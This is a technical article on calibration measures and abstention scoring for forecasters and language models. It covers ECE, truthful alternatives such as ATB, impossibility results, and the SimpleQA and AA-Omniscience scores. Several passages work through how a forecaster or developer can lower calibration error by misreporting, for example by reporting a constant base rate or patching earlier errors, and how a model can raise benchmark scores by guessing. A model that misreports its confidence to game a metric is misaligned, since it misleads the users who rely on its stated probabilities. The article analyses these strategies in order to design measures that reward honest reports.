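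The honest forecaster's error in this example shrinks toward zero as the number of blocks grows, but it doesn't if every coin has a slightly different bias between 1/4 and 3/4. Each honest report about a coin then forms its own group and differs from the outcome by at least 1/4. Since a third of the steps are coin tosses, the honest forecaster's ECE stays above 1/12 however many blocks there are. The strategic forecaster still gets zero by reporting 1/2 for every coin and patching as before.

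A forecaster can also misreport early to prepare for later events. In another example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 300 fair coin tosses might precede 300 events that are certain to happen. The strategic forecaster says 5/8 from the start, although she knows 1/2 is right for the coins. The tosses produce about 150 heads, and she keeps saying 5/8 for roughly the first 100 certain events. About 250 of the 400 events with that forecast have then happened, which matches 5/8. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, likewise distinguish correcting for earlier forecasts from hedging against uncertainty that may arise later.

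### Calibration without knowledge

Patching still relies on knowing some outcomes in advance. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the events. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster uses a deterministic rule, Nature can win by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But if she randomizes her forecasts and Nature must choose the weather without seeing the draw, she can bring the gap between stated and observed frequencies as close to zero as she likes on any sequence.

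Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". Hart's own proof is short. Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including any randomness in it. She could then calculate each day's probability of rain and report it, rounded to the nearest 10%. She would say 70% only when the true probability was between 65% and 75%. After enough of those days, luck would add at most 5 points of error, so it would rain on 60% to 80% of them.

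So for every strategy of Nature, the forecaster has a reply with a calibration error of at most 10 points. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite two-player games, implies that one randomised strategy achieves the same bound against every strategy of Nature. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, which means 1,000 days for 10 points and a million days for one point.

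The minimax proof does not specify the strategy, but Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple kind whose new errors tend to offset old ones. Suppose it has rained too often on days when the forecast was 40%, and too rarely on days when it was 50%. The forecaster chooses between these two numbers with a weighted coin. Rain would improve the record for 50% and worsen the record for 40%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weights, the expected harm and benefit nearly balance whether or not it rains. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it manages the record of past forecasts instead of predicting the weather.

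A language model that answers a whole benchmark before seeing any labels cannot use this method, but an agent that learns each outcome before the next question could. The result matters mainly because it limits what a good calibration score can prove. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration is not a test of expertise and recommend the Brier score for that purpose.

### Truthfulness gaps across existing measures

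Haghtalab and colleagues checked the existing calibration measures besides ECE and found similar problems in all of them. They also asked whether each measure is complete (on large samples, the average error vanishes for calibrated forecasts) and sound (it does not vanish for miscalibrated ones). Their table gives the total error over T forecasts in an example chosen to disadvantage honest forecasters.

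| Measure | Complete | Sound | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | Yes | Grows like T | 0 |
| Maximum swap regret | Yes | Yes | Grows like T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Grows like √T | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | Yes | Yes | Grows like √T | 0 |
| Interval calibration error | Yes | Yes | Grows like √T | 0 |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | Yes | Yes | Grows like √T | 0 |
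| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | Grows like √T | Stays bounded |
| Proper scoring rules | No | Yes | Best possible | No better than honesty |

Distance from calibration is the smallest total change that would make the reports perfectly calibrated. Interval calibration error is a binned ECE with a penalty for wide bins, and the Laplace-kernel version resembles smooth calibration error with a different family of weights. U-calibration error and maximum swap regret measure how much users could lose by acting on the forecasts. Proper scores are not complete because they also penalize unavoidable uncertainty. Someone who correctly gives a fair coin 50% has an average Brier loss of 0.25 no matter how many flips she forecasts. The same researchers later designed a measure that is complete, sound and approximately truthful by scoring random subsets of the forecasts.

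The worst cases in the table don't show whether honest forecasters usually have higher calibration error than strategic ones. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that they do for smooth calibration error whenever outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The honest forecaster's total error then grows at least as fast as √T, while some strategic forecaster's total error grows no faster than a power of log T.

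Suppose a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times. A forecaster who always says 50% typically ends up about 40 heads away from an even split. A strategic forecaster says 50% for the first 5,000 tosses and, for example, sees 35 more heads than expected. She then says 54%, which is slightly too high, so the surplus shrinks by 0.04 per toss on average and disappears after roughly 900 tosses. Because 50% and 54% are close together, the two errors nearly cancel under the smooth measure, and her total error so far is at most about 2.4. She then repeats the strategy on the remaining tosses.

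### Recalibrating after training

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities after training, using held-out questions. In temperature scaling, they divide the raw scores behind the probabilities by a single constant, which can make an overconfident model less confident without changing its answers. They can also group answers by reported probability and replace each group's report with its accuracy. If answers reported at 70% are right 40% of the time, the system reports 40% instead.

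Relabelling can be a real improvement. Foster and Hart note that replacing each report with the observed average for its group removes the whole calibration term from the Brier loss and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The model that exaggerated by reporting 1, 0.6 and 0 would report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and its loss would fall from 0.172 to 0.156. The correction is exact only in hindsight, since the averages may differ on new questions.

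But developers can use the same step to apply the base-rate strategy. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a popular image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, then tested it on 40,000 others, using that accuracy as its confidence for every image.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier loss |
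|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence every time | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant's ECE is more than ten times lower than that of temperature scaling, the most serious competitor in the test, but the constant ranks last on both proper scores. Log loss rose partly because the experiment divided the remaining probability equally among all the other categories, but the confidence figure had also lost all its information about individual images.

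Reporting a constant confidence leaves the answers unchanged, so accuracy does not reveal it. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers, including early studies of language models, reported only accuracy and variants of ECE. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but anyone who compares calibration methods on these measures alone would have to rank the constant first.

### The case for ECE

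The best reason to care about calibration is that people can act on calibrated probabilities without studying the forecaster first. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who lands in a new city and hears the chance of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance is above 70%, and a more cautious traveller can use 20%. Locals might learn from past forecasts how to interpret an uncalibrated one, but a visitor hasn't seen those forecasts.

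They also describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were uncalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than was forecast. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the team stopped making this correction. A proper score would have reflected the improvement in the forecasts, but the team could not have learned from it whether to take the numbers at face value.

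Defenders can add that misreporting often gains very little on a large test. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, the expected ECEs in the running example fall to 0.0054 for honest reporting and 0.0039 for the constant. The difference of 0.0015 is negligible beside the ECEs of 0.069 and 0.255 measured for Qwen3 4B. Gokul and colleagues show formally that if the scorer subtracts a suitable allowance for luck from the smooth calibration error, and the allowance shrinks as the test grows, then the most that misreporting can gain also approaches zero.

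A large sample works well against patching, at least for smooth calibration error. It works less well against base-rate reporting, partly because it only removes the penalty for honesty. Always reporting the base rate still gives a population ECE of zero, so a developer who optimises ECE has no reason to prefer the informative model.

Misreporting can also lower ECE because real models have imperfect beliefs. Suppose a model sincerely believes the exaggerated probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. Its honest reports then have an ECE of 0.10, apart from chance variation. Reporting 0.6 for every answer instead brings the ECE close to zero but raises the Brier loss from 0.172 to 0.24. Adding questions to the test does not reduce this incentive to misreport.

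The traveller's argument fails here too, because a user can take the constant report of 60% at face value but cannot use it to decide which answers to trust. Suppose she gains one point by relying on a right answer and loses one by relying on a wrong answer, so she relies on any answer with a confidence above 50%. With accurate honest reports, she relies on the 70 easier answers and gains 54 − 16 = 38 points. With the constant report, she relies on all 100 and gains 60 − 40 = 20. If she instead loses four points for a wrong answer, she needs a confidence above 80%. She then gains 36 − 4 × 4 = 20 points from the easiest group with honest reports, and relies on no answers with the constant report.

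## Calibration measures designed to reward honest reports

The Brier score already gives forecasters their best expected result when they are honest, but a calibration measure with the same property is still useful because a Brier loss does not show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A loss of about 0.24 could come from someone who says 60% about events that happen 60% of the time, or from someone who says 90% about events that happen 71% of the time.

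The calibration term of the Brier loss would distinguish these two, but using it alone brings back the incentive to misreport. On the 100-question test, its expected value is 0.0049 for honest reports and 0.0024 for a constant 0.6. Since 2024, researchers have therefore looked for truthful calibration measures, which should approach zero for calibrated forecasters and have their lowest expected value when forecasters report the true probabilities.

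### Completeness and soundness

A measure that always equals zero is truthful but useless, so a calibration measure also has to be complete and sound. Hartline and colleagues define both properties for T pairs of reports and outcomes drawn independently from one distribution. The distribution is calibrated if, for every v, events with a report of v happen with probability v. A measure is complete if its expected error tends to zero as T grows, for every calibrated distribution. It is sound if, for every miscalibrated distribution, the expected error stays above some positive number once T is large.

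Haghtalab and colleagues had used weaker conditions, which mainly concern forecasters who give the same probability every time. Some poor measures meet these conditions, including one that adds the squared difference between the average report and the average outcome to the share of reports of 0% or 100% that turn out wrong. This measure would approach zero for a model that reports 80% on answers that are right 40% of the time and 40% on equally many answers that are right 80% of the time. ECE without bins also meets the weaker conditions but is not complete under the stricter definition, because an honest forecaster who makes fine distinctions can have a large ECE on a test of any length.

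Completeness and soundness seem to conflict with truthfulness. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. Reporting 50% every time is calibrated, and so is reporting each outcome exactly, but the reports halfway between these (25%, 75%, 25% and so on) are badly miscalibrated. A calibration error therefore has to rise and then fall as reports move from 50% towards the outcomes, whereas the loss under the Brier score falls steadily.

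Hartline and colleagues explain why this does not rule out a truthful measure when the outcomes are independent. A forecaster who is unsure whether the events are fair coin flips or a fixed alternating pattern believes that the outcomes are correlated. She cannot express that belief with any list of independent probabilities, including one halfway between the two lists of reports.

### Subsampled smooth calibration error

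Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the first approximately truthful calibration measure, the subsampled smooth calibration error. The scorer tosses a fair coin for each forecast to decide whether to include it, then computes the total smooth calibration error on the included forecasts. The measure is the average of this total over all possible selections.

Random selection removes the gain from patching because the forecaster cannot know whether the scorer will include both an old error and the later error meant to cancel it. In the block example, an honest forecaster's only error in each block comes from the coin toss. That error contributes +1/2 a quarter of the time, −1/2 a quarter of the time, and nothing when the scorer leaves it out. A strategic forecaster makes two opposite errors in each block. Half the time the scorer includes both or neither, so the total is zero. Otherwise one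 error remains, and it is equally likely to be +1/2 or −1/2.

The two forecasters therefore have the same distribution of errors, with an expected total of about 2.8 over 100 blocks. Without subsampling, the strategic forecaster would have had zero error. Subsampling removes her advantage in this example, but it does not penalise her for saying 50% about events she knows for certain.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve, even if the outcomes are correlated. The proof relates both errors to the total variance of the outcomes. When this variance is large, subsampling adds noise of about its square root, which no strategy can avoid, and the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of this noise. This rules out the very large advantages that strategic forecasters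 have under the older measures. But misreporting could still reduce a forecaster's error, by as much as half if the multiple is two.

### The averaged two-bin calibration error

If a forecaster makes all her reports before seeing any outcomes, exact truthfulness is possible. Hartline and colleagues achieve it by dividing the reports into two bins at a random cut q, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In each bin, the scorer adds up the differences between reports and outcomes and squares the total. The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) is

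ATB = average over q of [(Σ_{r<q} (r − y))² + (Σ_{r≥q} (r − y))²] / T²

where r is a report, y is its outcome (0 or 1) and T is the number of questions.

To see why honesty is best, fix a cut and consider one bin. The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. If p is the true probability for each question, then

E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Var(Σy)

The reports do not add to the variance because the forecaster chose them before seeing the outcomes. The outcomes are independent, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, Σp(1 − p).

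Now add the two bins together. Every question is in exactly one bin, so the variances always add up to the same total for the whole test, wherever the cut falls. Averaging over all cuts gives

E[ATB] = ATB with p in place of y + Σp(1 − p)/T²

The first term is an average of squares, and honest reports make it zero. The second term does not depend on the reports. Therefore, no other strategy can have a lower expected error.

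Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't reliably reward honest reports because it adds the groups' absolute errors, so pooling questions into fewer groups tends to lower its expected value. If each group's total error is squared before adding, the part of the expected value due to chance is the same for any grouping.

The measure is sound because the cut is random. With a single bin, overestimates could cancel underestimates anywhere on the scale, and the two-way misreport of 80% and 40% would again go unnoticed. Cuts between 40% and 80% separate the two errors. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for any miscalibrated forecaster, enough cuts reveal the miscalibration to keep the average above zero.

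These are the expected values for four ways of reporting on the running example, when the examiner draws the questions at random.

| Reports | ATB, 100 questions | ATB, 10,000 questions | Brier loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest (0.9, 0.6 or 0.2) | 0.00156 | 0.000016 | 0.156 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.0024 | 0.000024 | 0.240 |
| Exaggerated (1, 0.6 or 0) | 0.0069 | 0.0052 | 0.172 |
| 1 on every answer | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.400 |

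As the test gets longer, the errors of the two calibrated strategies shrink in proportion to its length, while those of the two miscalibrated strategies level off. The numbers look small because the measure squares the errors.

Honest reporting beats the constant report here only because the questions are drawn at random. If the test always contained exactly 40, 30 and 30 questions of the three kinds, both strategies would have an expected error of 0.00156. A random draw sometimes includes unusually many hard questions, and always saying 0.6 then overestimates the number of right answers. A model that sees the whole test first can avoid this by reporting its average belief about those questions. This version of the base-rate strategy ties with honest reporting.

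### Truthful versions of binned ECE

The same proof works for any number of bins, so small changes can repair binned ECE. The usual squared version squares the average error in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the questions. This is equivalent to dividing each bin's squared total error by the bin's size and by T. A calibrated forecaster then expects each occupied bin to contribute the average of p(1 − p) in that bin, divided by T, so using more bins raises the expected error.

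This explains the figures at the start of the section. Honest reports fall into three bins, which together contribute (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.16)/100 = 0.0049, while the constant report falls into one bin and contributes 0.24/100 = 0.0024.

Hartline and colleagues remove the incentive by putting the same number of questions in every bin. The scorer sorts the reports, breaks ties at random, and divides the list into equal parts. All squared totals then have the same divisor whatever the forecaster reports. If the number of bins is about the cube root of T, the number of questions (ten bins of 100 for a test of 1,000 questions), the measure is also complete and sound.

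Lu and colleagues extended this to questions with more than two possible answers. One version treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no event, computes the squared binned error for each, and averages the results. This version is truthful without further changes.

Confidence calibration, which uses only the probability of a model's top-ranked answer, needs a correction because the model can change which answer it is scored on. Suppose an image classifier with ten categories estimates that the most likely one has a 50% chance of being right. If it reports this honestly, the image adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the total variance. It could instead report 10% for all ten categories, and the tie-breaking rule might select one that really has a 10% chance. That would add only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the classifier would get a better expected score by giving a worse answer.

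Lu and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty, the share of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. An answer with probability p of being right then adds 1 − p² in total, which is 0.75 for the best category and 0.99 for the poor one. The constant bonus for correct answers in Shuford's tests solved much the same problem. Language models also choose the answers whose probabilities they report, so a truthful confidence measure for them needs a similar correction.

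Lu and colleagues tested the new measures on classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They took snapshots of nine kinds of neural network during training and adjusted each snapshot by temperature scaling. Changing the number of bins can reverse a ranking based on standard ECE, but with every bin count they tried, the corrected errors kept falling as the classifiers improved.

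This is good evidence that the new measures give steadier rankings, but the rankings may be steady mainly because they reflect predictive quality rather than calibration. For a nearly calibrated model, the expected truthful error is close to a proper loss divided by the number of questions. In the extreme case of one question per bin, the truthful binned error for yes-or-no events is exactly the Brier loss divided by the number of questions. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking guarantees may fail for language models after post-training, because those models' confidence can be too badly calibrated.

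### The impossibility of exact truthfulness in sequential prediction

The proof for ATB does not hold when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next report. She can then choose a later question's bin based on earlier luck. In the block example, patching cancels the errors exactly and gives an ATB of zero.

Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no complete and sound calibration measure for sequential prediction is exactly truthful, even if all outcomes are independent. They note that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results.

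The argument is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose n fair coin tosses are followed by n events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads for each toss and 100% for each later event. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every toss comes up tails. All n of her 50% forecasts were then for events that didn't happen, so her record looks badly miscalibrated even though she reported honestly.

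After such a run of tails, a strategic forecaster keeps forecasting 50% for the events she knows are certain. Her record ends with 2n forecasts of 50%, and exactly half of those events have happened. The record looks perfectly calibrated, so for large n a complete and sound measure gives it a lower error than the honest record. If she reports honestly in every other case, her error in those cases equals the honest forecaster's, so her expected error is lower overall.

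A measure that depends on the order of forecasts needs a longer argument. Gokul and colleagues start with a calibrated sequence in which every report is 50% and every outcome is a coin toss. They replace the report-outcome pairs one at a time with pairs from a miscalibrated distribution, in which the report is 50% if the outcome is 0 and 100% if it is 1. The expected error must be higher at the end than at the start, so at least one replacement must raise it. That replacement only changes the report from 50% to 100% when the event happens. So after some history, reporting 50% instead of 100% for an event that is certain to happen must lower the expected error.

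This argument guarantees only a tiny gain because the history may be extremely rare. For T forecasts, the gain is at least 4/(T × 2^T) times the gap between the measure's expected errors on the miscalibrated and calibrated sequences. With 100 forecasts, that is about 3 × 10⁻³² of the gap. A version with biased coins gives a stronger bound: the largest possible gain cannot shrink exponentially as T grows. The gain could still be too small to matter in practice.

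Gokul and colleagues also construct measures that come close to the limit. They take the average smooth calibration error, subtract a threshold that shrinks as the sequence gets longer, and replace negative results with zero. Over T forecasts, an honest forecaster's error is typically about 1/√T, and the threshold is larger, for instance 1/T^(1/4). On a long sequence, the honest forecaster therefore almost always scores zero, so a strategic forecaster has almost nothing to gain. With this threshold and a million forecasts, the formula for the maximum gain gives less than 10⁻¹⁴, although the theorem covers only sufficiently long sequences.

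The threshold also hides small errors. With a million forecasts, the smooth calibration error must exceed 0.03 to count. Adding the Brier loss with a small weight, also 1/T^(1/4), gives forecasters a reason to be honest below the threshold. It also makes honesty nearly optimal in relative terms, with a ratio that approaches one, because no strategy can have an expected Brier loss below the unavoidable variance of the outcomes. Both the threshold and the weight vanish as T grows, so the measure remains complete and sound.

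Gokul and colleagues show that a measure cannot be exactly truthful while meeting even the weaker definitions of completeness and soundness from 2024. If events have a 75% chance of happening, a measure that is exactly truthful even for correlated outcomes must give honest reports of 75% an expected error at least a third as large as that of always reporting 50%. The honest forecaster's error therefore cannot vanish unless the error for always reporting 50% also vanishes.

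### Measures for people who act on forecasts

Smooth calibration error gives nearby reports nearly the same weight, but a small difference in a forecast can change what a user does. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao study measures that bound how much users can lose by acting on the forecasts. U-calibration error is the largest shortfall any user has from following the forecasts rather than the best constant forecast. A measure is decision-theoretic if it is always at least some fixed fraction of U-calibration error.

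These measures can reward a forecaster for exaggerating her uncertainty before any errors have occurred. Suppose half the events have a 20% chance of happening and the other half have an 80% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances, a user whose threshold for acting is just above 20% ignores the first group. Whenever slightly more than 20% of those events happen, the user would have done better by acting every time, as she would have done with a constant forecast above her threshold. Random variation therefore gives the honest forecaster an error that grows like √T.

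The forecaster can avoid nearly all of this error by saying 40% and 60% instead. A user whose threshold is just above 40% still ignores the first group, but she regrets it only if more than 40% of those events happen. The chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of events. Random subsampling does not prevent this, because the forecaster relies on a safety margin and not on errors that cancel.

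This margin leaves users worse off. Suppose a user gains 7 points if she acts and the event happens, and loses 3 if she acts and it does not, so she acts when the forecast is above 30%. She averages 2.5 points per event with honest forecasts, because she acts only on the likelier events, but only 2 with the hedged forecasts, because she always acts. U-calibration error does not capture this loss because the best constant forecast would also have given her an average of 2.

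Qiao and Zhao propose step calibration error, which adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a cutoff and takes the largest total, in absolute value, across all cutoffs. With 1,000 events, the hedged forecasts have an expected total of −100 at a cutoff of 40%, whereas honest forecasts typically have a step calibration error of around 10. A subsampled version of the measure is truthful up to a constant factor when the outcomes are independent.

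The same guarantee cannot hold for every sequence. In one counterexample, each event has a probability very close to 50% that depends on earlier outcomes. If an event happens, all later probabilities are slightly higher than its own, and if it does not, they are slightly lower. At the end, there is a threshold such that every event with a probability below it happened and every event above it did not. A user with that threshold who relied on honest forecasts would have been wrong every time.

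A decision-theoretic measure must therefore give honest forecasts an error that grows like T. If the measure is also suitably complete, always forecasting 50% gives an error that grows only like √T. This sequence requires extremely precise control over the probabilities. If a little random noise affects each probability, the subsampled step error is again approximately truthful, with a factor that grows slowly as the noise gets smaller.

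### The small reward for knowing more

A truthful calibration measure gives a forecaster little reason to learn more. A forecaster who always reports 0.6 is calibrated if the event happens 60% of the time, so any complete measure must give that forecaster an error that approaches zero as the test gets longer. Lu and colleagues prove that a truthful measure never gives the more informative of two calibrated forecasters a higher expected error, but this does not guarantee a large advantage.

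For calibrated forecasters on randomly drawn questions, the expected ATB equals the expected Brier loss divided by the number of questions. On the 100-question test, the expected ATB is therefore only 0.00084 (0.084/100) lower for honest reports than for the constant report. The constant report's error on a single test has a standard deviation of about 0.0034, four times as large as that difference. A longer test does not make the difference easier to detect, because the difference and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.084, nearly four standard errors on the same 100 questions.

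When beliefs are wrong, ATB has the same weakness as ECE. If a model sincerely believes the exaggerated probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, replacing all its reports with 0.6 reduces its ATB on 10,000 questions by a factor of more than 200, although its Brier loss rises. Recalibrating the model to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would be better on both measures, but a developer who looked only at ATB would see almost no difference between the recalibrated reports and a constant 0.6.

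## Scores that give credit for not answering

The measures so far all require a probability for every question. Most language-model benchmarks collect only an answer, so a model that is unsure can guess or decline. The relative scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is a penalty of the scorer's choosing. If a model believes that its answer is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

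p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and not answering scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when the probability of being correct is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75%, and 9 gives 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute the rule to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper dealt with the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. They also describe an equivalent score without negative numbers, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns partial credit t. Answering then raises the expected score when p, the probability of being right, exceeds t, so a partial credit of 0.75 has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for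 a wrong answer.

Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero and a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that on MMLU, a widely used four-option exam, a random guess scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores 0. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on written exams. The bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest student would write "sometime in autumn".

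These are the average scores per question on the 100-question test. The third strategy is to answer only the easiest group, where the model is right 90% of the time.

| Strategy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer everything | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Skip the hardest group | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.90 |
| Answer only the easiest group | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0 |
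| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each column, the best strategy is to answer the groups whose probability is above the threshold. When L = 9, the easiest group's probability equals the threshold, so answering it scores the same as not answering. The column for L = 1 shows the net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

### From one threshold to a proper score

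A single threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. When L = 1, a model that is 51% sure and a model that is 99% sure both answer, and neither can express how sure it is. Testing at 50%, 75% and 90% sorts confidence into four bands, but still does not distinguish 76% from 89%.

Using every threshold at once recovers the exact belief. Suppose the model gives an answer and reports a probability q, and the scorer then plays one game for each threshold t between 0 and 1. In each game an abstention earns the partial credit t. The scorer submits the model's answer if q is greater than t and abstains on its behalf otherwise. Averaged over all the games, the score is

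q + (1 − q²)/2 = 1 − (1 − q)²/2 if the answer is right

(1 − q²)/2 = 1/2 − q²/2 if the answer is wrong

The terms with squares are half the Brier loss, so the average is a strictly proper score. The games also show why misreporting lowers the expected score. If a model believes 0.6 and reports 0.8, the scorer submits its answer in every game with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, where abstaining would have earned more. This lowers the average score by 0.02, which is half of (0.8 − 0.6)². Any other misreport likewise leads to wrong decisions over some range of thresholds.

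A right answer also gets an extra half point, which works like the bonus that Shuford and colleagues gave in the 1960s for answers that students wrote themselves. An honest model's expected score is (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, so the model scores best by giving the answer it rates most likely. On the 100-question test, honest reports average 0.722 and a constant report of 0.6 averages 0.68. Answering in every game averages 0.60, and never answering averages 0.50.

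Weighting the thresholds differently produces other proper scores, as Gneiting and Raftery explained for the logarithmic score. If the scorer uses penalties instead of partial credit and averages over the same thresholds, a right answer scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). This score is also strictly proper, but a wrong answer scores −1.40 at a stated confidence of 90%, −3.62 at 99%, and negative infinity at 100%, because the penalty L grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. A developer could use either average as a training reward.

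### The F-score on SimpleQA

Many benchmarks give credit for abstaining without specifying how confident a model should be before it answers. The scoring still implies a confidence threshold, which can be surprising. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, each with a single indisputable answer. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

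They summarise the grades with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among those attempted. If a model attempts m of N questions and gets c right, the shares are c/N and c/m, so

F = 2/(N/c + m/c) = 2c/(N + m)

On the 100-question test, the F-score is 120/200 = 0.60 for answering everything, 108/170 = 0.635 for skipping the hardest group, and 0 for never answering, so it rewards some abstention.

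When a model attempts one more question, the denominator of the F-score goes up by 1 whether or not the answer is right, and the numerator goes up by 2p on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The expected F-score rises if 2p is greater than the current F, so the threshold for answering is F/2. At an F-score of 0.635 the threshold is about 32%, so the model in the example should attempt the 60% group and skip the 20% group.

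To maximize its F-score, a weak model should guess far more often than a strong one. GPT-4o had an F-score of 0.384 in 2024, so any answer with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score on average. For Claude 3 Haiku, which had an F-score of 0.082, the threshold was about 4%.

Wei and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. Crediting Adam Kalai, they warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess when it is at least 50% sure. Their proof is correct, but the threshold is 50% only for a model whose F-score is already perfect, and it is lower for every other model.

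"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" suggests avoiding this loophole in the F-score by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, but concedes that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. A penalty of 1 would have changed the paper's ranking. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 0.384 to 0.350, but with the penalty it scores −0.226 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −0.072. All eight models in the paper would have scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked first.

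Accuracy among attempted questions rewards a model for skipping questions it might get wrong. On the 100-question test, it reaches 90% when the model answers only the easiest group. A model could reach 100% by answering one question it is certain of. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark that reports both this measure and overall accuracy, notes that this measure encourages models not to attempt questions, whereas guessing is the best strategy for overall accuracy.

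### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a fixed penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the net score multiplied by 100, so its threshold is 50%. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not by how much.

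The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. On the 100-question test, a model that answers everything has a rate of 40/40 = 100%, one that skips the hardest group has a rate of 16/46 = 35%, and one that never answers has the best possible rate, 0%.

Even a correct answer can raise the hallucination rate. If the model that skips the hardest group answers one of those 30 questions correctly, its 16 errors are out of 45 questions instead of 46, and its rate rises from 34.8% to 35.6%. Answering a question instead of skipping it never lowers the rate, however likely the answer is to be correct.

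The index is accuracy minus a penalty, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. In November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, despite slightly lower accuracy (36%), because it guessed less often.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked 4th of the 36 models they tested, though no real model came close to doing so (the lowest attempt rate was 42%). They suggest halving the penalty as a possible remedy, which would lower the threshold to one third. But the ranking reflects the models' behavior at least as much as the index's design. A model that answered only when its actual chance of being right was above 50% would have a positive expected score,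 so the 33 models below zero were answering too many questions.

A fourth grade, "partially correct", covers answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" where the answer key has 24.8. The index gives these answers 0, the same as an abstention. Suppose a model believes that its exact figure has a 40% chance of being right and that a rounded figure has a 90% chance of being graded partially correct. If an exact figure that misses is always graded wrong, the exact answer has an expected score of −0.2 and the rounded one −0.1. Abstaining still scores higher, at 0, but a model that tends to answer anyway can avoid most of the expected penalty for wrong answers by rounding, and free-text answers can be vague in many more ways.

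Hallucination rates differed widely among the models tested in 2025. Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 at high effort, but its hallucination rate was 64%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, although it got 16% of the questions right. Some models therefore guessed much more than others when they did not know the answer. These rates do not establish which model is best at recognising what it knows, because a general reluctance to answer would also produce a low rate.

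### Risk and coverage

Varying the threshold and plotting the results is one way to separate knowledge from reluctance to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The model in the example has a selective risk of 10% at 40% coverage, 23% at 70% and 40% at 100%. If it abstained at random, its selective risk would be 40% at every level of coverage.

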